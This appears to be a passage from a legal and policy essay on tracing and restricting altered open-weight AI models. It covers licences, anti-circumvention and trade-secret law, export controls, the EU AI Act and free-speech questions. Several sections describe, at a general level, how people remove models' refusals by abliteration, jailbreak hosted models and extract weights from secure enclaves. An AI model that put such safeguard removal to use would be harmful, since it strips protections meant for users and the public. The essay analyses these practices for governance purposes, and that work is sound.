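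A tiny p-value does not rule out human error, such as a mislabelled file or a mistake in the training records. Kuditipudi and colleagues discovered by accident that a widely used Pythia model matched the training order of a different data set from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of 10^-60. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's origin.

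### Llama 3-V and Pangu

Two public disputes show how such evidence works in practice. In May 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said it cost less than $500 to train. Users noticed its code and settings closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest.

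The strongest evidence that Llama 3-V was derived from MiniCPM was that it could also read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips in Tsinghua's collection, and made similar mistakes. MiniCPM's developers had taught their model to read these characters using scans that they had labelled themselves and not published. In early June, two members of the Llama 3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

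The bamboo characters worked much like a planted fingerprint, because outsiders did not have the data. A test for common ancestry would have been less useful, since both teams presented their models as built on Meta's Llama 3. To show copying, an investigator had to establish that one model was the other's parent, not just its sibling. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) provides a benchmark for this task. It contains 411 pairs of models, many of them closely related, and in 22 of the pairs one model is the true parent of the other.

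The second dispute ended less clearly. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-weight model, on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention modules, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. It then compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in different models. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most of the other pairs tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

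This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9, and even unrelated models resembled each other somewhat. The method does not give the probability that two independently trained models would score 0.927, and a dozen models are too few to estimate it well. In the method's favour, Yoon and colleagues found equally close matches between several known derivatives and their parents, including a model that Alibaba had made by the kind of conversion they suspected Huawei of using. The second test by Zhu and colleagues, which can compare individual modules in models of different designs, might have provided firmer evidence.

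Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July and said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also found a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the technology site TMTPost. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the notice, but it does not show whether Huawei also borrowed the weights.

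HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* notes that Alibaba owns the newspaper, which complicates its coverage. No court or independent body has publicly settled the question. The Llama 3-V case ended quickly because members of the team admitted fault, but a similarity score is not enough to settle a dispute when a large company denies the claim.

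### Descent, breach and harm

Even proof that one model was derived from another does not show that anyone broke a rule. *One Token Is Enough* found that Palmyra X5, a service sold as the American company Writer's own model, gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The paper does not accuse Writer of wrongdoing and says there may be harmless explanations. Alibaba's licence for that model also allows commercial use and modification, so a confirmed link might embarrass the seller without giving Alibaba much of a legal claim.

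Most derivatives on a public site are legal and openly declared. Even a perfect lineage test would flag all of them, because it detects only whether one model derives from another and cannot determine whether the maker had permission. To prove a breach, the developer would also need to show which licence applied and what the maker did with the model. Tracing is most useful against firms that have hidden a model's origin to avoid a licence condition.

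A lineage test does not measure whether a derivative is harmful. It would give similar results for an abliterated Llama and a Llama adapted for tutoring children, because both have the same parent. An investigator would have to ask the model dangerous questions to find out whether it still refuses them. Many makers of uncensored models name the original in the title because it attracts downloads, so a lineage test would add little information about those models.

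If a criminal group or an intelligence service retrains a model on its own machines and never shares it, investigators cannot test the model directly. They might still have text that it produced, and Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to trace models from text alone. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens even when the model was unaltered. Another, which involved retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data, needed only a few hundred tokens. But in small-scale experiments, this second method could no longer trace the model after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training had used.

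## The case for legal penalties: licences, copyright and anti-circumvention law

Evidence that a company copied a model is useful to the developer only if a court or a hosting site will act on it. Supporters of legal penalties also argue that encryption and locks do not have to be unbreakable if breaking them carries a penalty. They only have to stop casual users, because the penalty deters companies that could afford to break them.

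The film and software industries have relied on this combination since 1998, when the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). According to the Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures*, a rights holders' defence of the law, breaking a digital lock may not itself infringe copyright but can do the same harm, because unlocked copies then circulate. The group considers the DMCA's ban on tools for breaking locks just as vital as its ban on breaking them.

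DVDs give some idea of how well anti-circumvention law works. In 1999, programmers published DeCSS, a short program that decrypts DVD films. US courts ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to remove DeCSS from its website, and in 2009 a judge stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a DVD copier. But free copies of DeCSS remained easy to find, and the law affected companies far more than people copying films at home.

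### What model licences forbid

Some licences restrict what people may do with a model, and a few restrict how they may change it. Many do neither.

| Licence | Fine-tuning | Removing refusals | Forbidden uses | Conditions for passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Allowed | Apparently forbidden | A long list, including weapons and malware | Include the licence, credit Llama and put "Llama" first in a new model's name |
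| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Allowed | Allowed | A shorter list, including exploiting children | Bind the next user to the same restrictions |
| MIT | Allowed | Allowed | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files |

Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, released in 2024, bars users from deliberately removing safety measures, which appears to cover abliteration. Most of its other rules concern what people do with the model.

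OpenRAIL-M is one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) and accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It lets people change the model as long as they avoid the uses it prohibits. It also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, which is practical only if the model is released in encrypted form.

The MIT and Apache licences come from open-source software. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache licence. A developer that chooses either licence gives up most of its right to object to alterations, so copyright law is of little help to it.

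### Remedies, and people who never agreed

When a user breaks a licence, the developer can end it. Llama's licence then requires the user to delete the model. The developer can also sue for breach of contract, but a court normally awards only enough to cover the loss. A company that gives a model away would struggle to show that it lost money when someone fine-tuned the model to stop refusing requests.

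A copyright claim can yield larger damages, because a US court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of loss if the developer registered the work in time. But not every breach of a licence infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over model railway software, an appeals court held that a user who ignored an open-source licence's attribution rules could be liable for infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another court held that players who used bots in World of Warcraft had breached their contract but not infringed copyright, because playing with a bot did not infringe any of the owner's exclusive rights. A ban on removing a model's refusals is closer to *Jacobsen*, since it concerns changes to the work, while a ban on asking the model about weapons is closer to *MDY*.

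Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. Suppose Anna accepts the Llama licence, abliterates the model and uploads it under another name without the licence. Ben downloads it and never sees Meta's terms. Meta can claim breach of contract against Anna but not against Ben. The OpenRAIL-M licence is meant to solve this by requiring anyone who redistributes the model to bind recipients to the same restrictions, but if a redistributor doesn't, the developer still has a contract claim only against that redistributor.

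The judges in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a leading case on software licences, likewise said that someone who finds a disc in the street would be bound by copyright but not by the licence. Meta would therefore need a copyright in the weights to act against Ben.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in model weights. US law protects only works with a human author, and a training program sets the weights. A person chooses the data and the goal, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.013 instead of 0.014. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are largely functional.

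If they are right, anyone can copy the weights without permission, and the developer has little to offer in return for the licence's restrictions. Contract claims might fail too, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would lose a way of preventing misuse, but they would still prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, because private terms can also obstruct research and competition.

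One argument for copyright in model weights compares them to compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's text into machine code, and copyright protects the result even though no person chose each digit. Henderson and Lemley do not think the comparison holds, because weights, unlike machine code, are not translated from something a person wrote.

Another reply is that developers make creative choices, especially in fine-tuning, where they may select examples to give a model a certain outlook. This is a better argument for copyright in the collection of examples than in the resulting weights. It is also a problem for the original developer, because the maker of an uncensored derivative could claim the same kind of creativity.

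The argument against contracts is weaker. In *ProCD*, the court enforced a licence on telephone listings that had no copyright protection. Later rulings have gone the other way, including one in 2022 that rejected a contract claim by the website Genius against Google over copied song lyrics. A developer can probably still hold a direct customer to a signed contract, particularly one that promises confidentiality. Its claim against a stranger who downloaded the weights is much less certain, and no US court appears to have settled the question.

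### The elements of section 1201

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A developer that wants to use it has to establish several things.

First, the lock must protect a copyrighted work. If weights have no copyright and the encrypted file contains nothing else, the section does not apply. The developer could add its own software to the file, since copyright clearly covers software. But in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program that loads the model is public, so the encrypted part might contain only weights. A court might also be sceptical of a program that the developer added only to get legal protection.

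The lock must also control access to the work. By statute, it does so if gaining access normally requires applying information or a process with the copyright owner's authority (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Passwords and decryption keys are standard examples of such information.

Circumvention means descrambling, decrypting, bypassing, removing or disabling the lock without permission. The Copyright Office notes that most district courts do not count the use of a valid password as circumvention, even by someone with no right to use it. Courts disagree on whether circumvention must also have some connection with copyright infringement. In a 2004 case about garage-door openers, an appeals court required one, but the court in *MDY* rejected that requirement.

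Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention* reproduces a separate rule that bans making, offering or supplying technology designed mainly to defeat an access control. The ban also covers tools that have little other commercial use, or that the seller markets for this purpose.

Some locks restrict copying or adaptation but let anyone read the work. Congress banned only the supply of tools for breaking these locks and left the act of breaking them legal. This distinction matters for locks that restrict fine-tuning.

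### Encrypted releases, model locks and abliteration

| Conduct | Access control? | Circumvention? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting weights from an enclave | Yes | Yes |
| Defeating a lock that needs a key, such as LLA | Probably | Arguable |
| Removing DLR-Lock | Probably not | Probably not, though the ban on tools might apply |
| Abliterating an open-weight model | No | No |

(All four depend on a copyrighted work being present.)

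Anti-circumvention law best fits an encrypted release, because the enclave needs the developer's key to decrypt the model. A customer who attacks the processor and reads the weights from its memory has bypassed that control, even if the enclave did the decrypting. A company that sold equipment for such attacks could be liable for supplying a circumvention tool.

The customer can still do some things the developer doesn't want without circumventing any protection. Someone who distils the model through ordinary prompts uses the access that the developer provided, and the same is probably true of a customer who slips disguised harmful examples into an approved training program. Once someone posts extracted weights online, anyone who downloads them has no protection to circumvent. Section 1201 could punish whoever extracted the model, but the developer would need another law to act against people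 who fine-tune the leaked copy.

Model locks are harder to classify. LLA's key unscrambles a model's internal values, so recovering the key looks like descrambling. An attacker who instead trains a replacement for the damaged part never recovers the original values, so the developer would have to argue that this bypasses the lock.

The developer might also face an objection based on *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), in which a printer manufacturer tried to use section 1201 to keep out rival toner cartridges. The court held that the printer's authentication check did not control access to its software, partly because any owner could read the code from the printer's memory. A developer using LLA could partly answer this objection, since the public can read the scrambled weights but not a working model. A developer using DLR-Lock would have almost no answer, because anyone can read and run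 the locked model and the lock only makes retraining expensive. At most, the ban on tools that defeat limits on adaptation would apply.

Abliteration of an open-weight model fits the section worst. The developer has published readable weights, and the user changes them without needing a key.

The Copyright Office considered safeguards of this kind in 2024, when Jonathan Weiss, supported by security companies and academics, asked for permission to get round them for research into bias in AI models. The Office examined three kinds: filters that screen prompts and answers, hidden instructions to the model, and training that teaches it to refuse. It concluded that none of them controls access to a work, because users need no code or special process to get answers and an almost unlimited range of prompts gets through.

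The Office was discussing jailbreaks of hosted services, and its opinion does not bind judges. But its reasoning applies more strongly to a model whose weights anyone can download. It implies that Heretic, which automates abliteration, is not a circumvention tool.

### Penalties for breaking a lock

The same chapter of the copyright statute, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, sets the penalties. A developer can ask a court for an injunction. It can also claim either its actual losses plus the offender's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each tool supplied. A court can triple the award for a repeat offence within three years.

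For a single extraction, a fixed sum of $2,500 would not deter anyone who wanted a model worth billions, but the sums add up quickly for companies that sell tools. In 2017, a court ordered the German firm Bossland to pay Blizzard about $8.6 million for selling game cheats that got round Blizzard's protections. The court counted 42,818 US sales at the minimum of $200 each.

Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and a later one up to ten years and $1 million. In 2022, Gary Bowser received a 40-month sentence for his part in a business that sold devices for playing pirated games on Nintendo consoles.

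A company that sold access to weights taken from an enclave would risk the same treatment. A hobbyist who extracted a model and gave it away would probably face only a civil claim. This gap is serious because a free upload can do more damage than a sale.

Section 1202 may also help developers that sign or label their models. It bans people from removing information about a work's owner if they know, or should know, that this will help someone infringe copyright. Each violation carries statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000. Deleting a signature file might count, but again only if the file goes with a copyrighted work.

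### Exemptions for research

Legal penalties can also deter researchers who look for flaws in models. In a joint letter, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to discourage good-faith testing. NTIA, the US agency that the Copyright Office must consult on exemptions, supported one for researchers.

The Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable but recommended against an exemption, because section 1201 did not seem to apply to it. The companies' terms of service and their power to close accounts held researchers back, and an exemption would not change either. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted the Office's recommendations that October.

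The decision therefore refused the researchers' request but gave them some reassurance about the DMCA. That reassurance would not cover anyone who broke the encryption on an enclave to study the model inside. They would need an exemption such as the existing one for good-faith security research, and these exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, not the distribution of tools for it.

Congress requires a new review every three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. Comments on ten proposed classes of exemption close on 22 March 2027, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

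*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the security research exemption is set for renewal. It also quotes the Office as confirming that non-profit academic researchers may break locks to compile AI training data, within the limits of another exemption. In this review, then, AI developers are partly the ones seeking access to locked works.

### European law

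The EU's 2001 copyright directive also bans breaking technical protection, but its scope differs from that of section 1201. It covers measures that restrict copying and adaptation as well as access, and it bans the act of breaking them as well as the tools. A lock against fine-tuning could therefore receive more protection in Europe. However, computer programs fall under a separate, weaker directive, which bans trade in the tools but not the act of breaking protection. The level of protection would depend largely on whether a court regarded weights as a program.

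In the EU, a separate right in databases could substitute for copyright in weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could protect weights as a collection of numbers, even without an author. The right rewards investment and could also cover the weights of a fine-tuned model. The 2001 directive also protects locks on databases covered by this right.

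A developer claiming the EU's database right over model weights would face two serious obstacles. First, the EU's highest court held in 2004 that the right covers investment in finding, checking or presenting existing data, but not in creating data, and training creates the weights. Second, the right is generally limited to people and companies based in the EU, which would exclude most American and Chinese developers. The French company Mistral could try to claim it, but OpenAI's American parent probably could not.

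### Trade secrets

Trade secret protection does not depend on authorship. Under US federal law, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. Closed weights easily meet this test. Courts can order the return of stolen material, award damages and add up to twice that amount as punishment. Thieves face up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if they intend to benefit a foreign government.

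Prosecutors have already used these laws in the AI industry. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers and of economic espionage.

An encrypted release can preserve secrecy, but the developer also needs a contract, because US law generally allows people to discover a secret by taking apart a product they obtained lawfully. The contract should forbid customers to extract the weights and require them to keep anything they learn confidential. Anyone who receives the weights can also be liable if they know, or should know, that someone obtained them improperly, so liability extends to some people whom neither the contract nor section 1201 covers.

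Publication ends trade secret protection, whether or not the developer intended it. In a California case, the DVD industry sought an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had posted DeCSS on his website. An appeals court ruled against the injunction in 2004 because the information had probably spread too widely to remain secret by the time the industry asked for one. A developer whose weights leaked could still sue whoever leaked them, but it would have to act within days to have much chance against later recipients. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer claim them as a secret, although its training data and methods may remain secret.

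### What developers have enforced

The best-known attempt to take a language model out of circulation followed the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA. In February of that year, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and copies began to spread through BitTorrent, which lets users exchange files directly.

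Meta sent copyright takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub. The DMCA protects hosting sites from damages if they respond promptly to such notices, so most remove the material before the claim is tested. If the uploader objects, the site restores the material unless the claimant goes to court. One notice led to the removal of llama-dl, a script by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. Presser said he was ready to contest the notice by arguing that copyright does not cover weights. No court ruled on that question in this dispute.

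The notices made the model harder to find but could not remove the BitTorrent copies. They may have had more effect on people who wanted to follow the rules. The university researchers behind Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to obtain the original weights separately. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with open weights and allowed most commercial use.

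Mistral reacted more mildly in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers leaked a compressed model to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

According to Henderson and Lemley, by the end of that year developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms but had never sought damages or an injunction. Most breaches are too small to justify a lawsuit, so the lack of lawsuits does not prove the terms are unenforceable. A developer also has reason to avoid court, because losing a case on copyright in weights would weaken its position against everyone else.

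Hosting sites now have less reason to fear copyright claims over what their users upload. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the US Supreme Court held that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without proof that it intended to contribute, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, said the ruling left a "hole in the law" that Congress may need to fill, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

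The ruling covered infringement but not the supply of circumvention tools, so a site that knowingly offered a program for breaking into enclaves might still be liable. Complaints about such tools are common for other software. Help Net Security reports that GitHub received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any earlier year it has reported on, though a few very large takedowns may account for the increase.

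## What governments can forbid, and whom they can reach

Copyright and licences help only developers willing to sue, and many licences already permit the changes that worry governments. A government can forbid conduct that a licence allows. It can also act through businesses that never alter a model, such as a data centre that rents out chips or a site that stores the files.

A law against unauthorised fine-tuning would have to stop people ranging from hobbyists to intelligence services, and a rule that reaches one group can easily miss the others.

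### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology, published the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many as were used to train the model in the earlier example. BIS planned to refuse most applications. Companies based in the United States and 18 friendly countries and territories could use an exception if they stored the weights securely.

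Published weights needed no licence, whatever the size of the model. NTIA had warned in 2024 that people could fine-tune away an open model's safeguards and freely distribute the result. BIS still concluded that, for now, the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. It knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the threshold would have risen as open models grew, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have cause to divert a closed model weaker than one they could download.

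Under the rule, a company could give a published model a relatively small amount of extra training and keep the new weights private without a licence, but controlled weights stayed controlled after alteration. A note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulations, applied this continued control to foreign-made weights that had been fine-tuned or compressed.

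The storage conditions also required a data centre to limit how fast data could leave through any interface. An interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow service, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning. For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, this restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. BIS was therefore willing to let customers use or fine-tune a controlled model as long as they could not take the weights away.

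The rule never took effect in practice. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply, but before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Even if fully enforced, the rule would have done little to prevent unauthorised fine-tuning. It exempted the open models that hobbyists alter, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights. It would mainly have affected developers of closed models, who already have commercial reasons to guard their models. A developer that wanted to offer encrypted releases abroad might also have needed a licence, because the weights inside the encrypted file are unpublished.

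### The order to Anthropic

In a letter of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against a hosted service. It told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials had heard of a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

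A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. The weights never left Anthropic's control, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is novel to claim that access to a model counts as an export. But the order worked within hours because one company controlled every copy. The same letter to the developer of an open-weight model would not have affected copies people had already downloaded. With an encrypted release, a government could order the developer to stop supplying keys.

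### Rented computing power

The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 controls computing power. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served this demand.

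Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to companies based in Macau or in 22 restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The same applies to a data centre that already has the chips and starts renting them to such companies.

The threshold is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s at full speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 750.

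This limit is low for training large models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But the limit is very high for fine-tuning. The table uses the chip speed assumed earlier and ignores the difficulty of splitting a small job among many chips.

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
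|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the example model on 10 million tokens | 3 × 10^18 | 10 seconds |
| Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10^21 | About 3 hours |
| Training it from scratch | 6 × 10^24 | About 8 months |
| Training a model at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

A Chinese company could therefore fine-tune almost any existing model without approaching the limit, and a single chip is enough for the smaller of the two fine-tuning jobs. The rule does not cover a hobbyist in Ohio or a start-up in Berlin. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticises American export controls in general for targeting the creation of models but not their later modification.

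The rule could still have an indirect effect, because Chinese developers with less computing power may release fewer or weaker open models, leaving people who alter models with less to work with. That depends on the rule surviving in court. BIS had earlier advised that export law did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law.

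### Proposals aimed at open models

American officials argued for much of 2026 over whether to restrict open models directly. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that the administration was considering extending its voluntary review of advanced models to open-weight ones, which were then exempt. A review before release could at least test how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

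Other proposals concern Chinese models. An essay in Lawfare mentions a plan to make companies liable for hosting them and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions are "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. None of these proposals would make it an offence to remove a model's safeguards.

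Export controls on open models would be a poor substitute for such an offence. Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little to prevent domestic misuse. A writer for Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but thinks developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

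California's legislature passed a strict version of this in 2024, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from their models and derivatives of them. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become its responsible developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Below either threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against alterations, including abliteration. This would have put the duty on a company that a court can find, but it could also have made that company unwilling to publish weights at all.

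American law has less influence over developers in China. Alibaba's Qwen models form the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's comparison of American and Chinese models. Beijing could restrict the supply of Chinese open models, but existing copies would remain in use. Discussing proposed Chinese export controls in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing wants to make clear that it can cut off open models but does not intend to do so now.

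### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the European market. A person who modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold for this at a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing work used to train the original.

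For the example model, one-third of 6 × 10^24 operations is 2 × 10^24. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens uses less than 1/600,000 of that, and the modifier would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Abliteration with 100,000 tokens of sample prompts would use even less, about 10^16 operations.

If the modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use one-third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is 10^25 operations for models that pose "systemic risk" and 10^23 for others. The example model is in the lower category, so its cutoff would drop to about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. Even fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would use only a tenth of that.

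Few derivatives come close to the threshold, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify. Even the developers of Llemma, the heavily retrained Llama 2 descendant used in the origin tests, would have fallen well short, because Meta had done most of the extra training to make the intermediate model, Code Llama.

The computation used to modify a model is easy to measure, and a high threshold spares thousands of firms from paperwork when they adapt a model to their own records. But computation is a bad measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals is one of the changes that needs the least of it. The EU could instead count any deliberate removal of safeguards as a reason to treat the modifier as a provider. Regulators would then have to deal with thousands of hobbyists, many of them anonymous, and would need a way to tell the removal of a safeguard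 from an ordinary change in how a model responds.

A modifier who crosses the threshold mostly has to document the modification and the data used for it. Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier duties. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, and publishing the weights does not exempt them. Developers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to make safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, taking account of how they release the model. Regulators could question whether a developer has met that standard if it publishes a systemic-risk model whose refusals anyone can remove in minutes.

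The original developer's duties cover only its own model, though, and a hobbyist whose changes fall below the threshold does not become the provider of the altered one. An abliterated model may therefore have no provider responsible for the alteration. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes more generally that current governance frameworks are not equipped for models that developers cannot recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. A firm that builds a service on an altered model still has duties, because the Act covers AI systems as well as the models inside them.

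### Banning a type of model

A criminal law can avoid the problem of thresholds by banning a kind of derivative outright. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. The House of Lords was still considering the bill at the end of 2025, and the wording may have changed since.

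The offence depends on what the tool is for. A general image model would not be covered just because someone could misuse it, but an adapter trained on abuse images would be, even if it took twenty minutes to make on a home computer. Possession alone is enough, so police who found such an adapter on a seized computer could charge its owner without finding any images. Unlike export controls and the AI Act, the offence would reach people who only download models.

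It also made safety work harder, because testing whether a model can produce such images may produce illegal ones. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests.

Legislators would find it harder to extend the approach to other dangerous models. Child abuse images have a fairly clear legal definition, and nobody has a legitimate reason to build a tool for making them. But a model that is good at virology could help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist. An abliterated general model will answer questions about ricin, but its maker may truthfully say they wanted it for writing romance novels. A law that required proof of a criminal purpose would exclude most makers of such models, while a law without that requirement would also cover novelists and security researchers.

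An American ban on the tools would also have to respect the limits the US Supreme Court set in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show children, because the law covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a real child. Congress later passed a narrower law against obscene images.

### Whether weights are speech

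The First Amendment could also protect the weights themselves. If publishing weights is speech, a law requiring permission to publish them would be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow.

The closest precedents concern software. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption code. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2001, a different court accepted that DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, was partly speech. It still upheld an order against the magazine *2600*, because the order concerned what the program did rather than the ideas it conveyed.

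Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights, which mainly give instructions to a machine, from source code, which programmers read to learn each other's ideas. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and therefore have a claim to be "pure speech". If they are, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, so the government would need to show a compelling reason and choose the least restrictive way to pursue it.

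Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for a file that no human can read, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody can read the data on a film disc either, and films are clearly speech. Courts would probably pay more attention to the reason for the law. A ban on models that write racist stories would be much harder to defend than a ban on models that write working malware, because it concerns what the models express rather than what they do.

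Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that Americans have a right to receive what models produce, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and design guardrails. If the First Amendment protects the choice of guardrails, it might also protect the choice to remove them. The maker of an uncensored model could then challenge a ban on abliteration, particularly one that listed the subjects a model must refuse to discuss.

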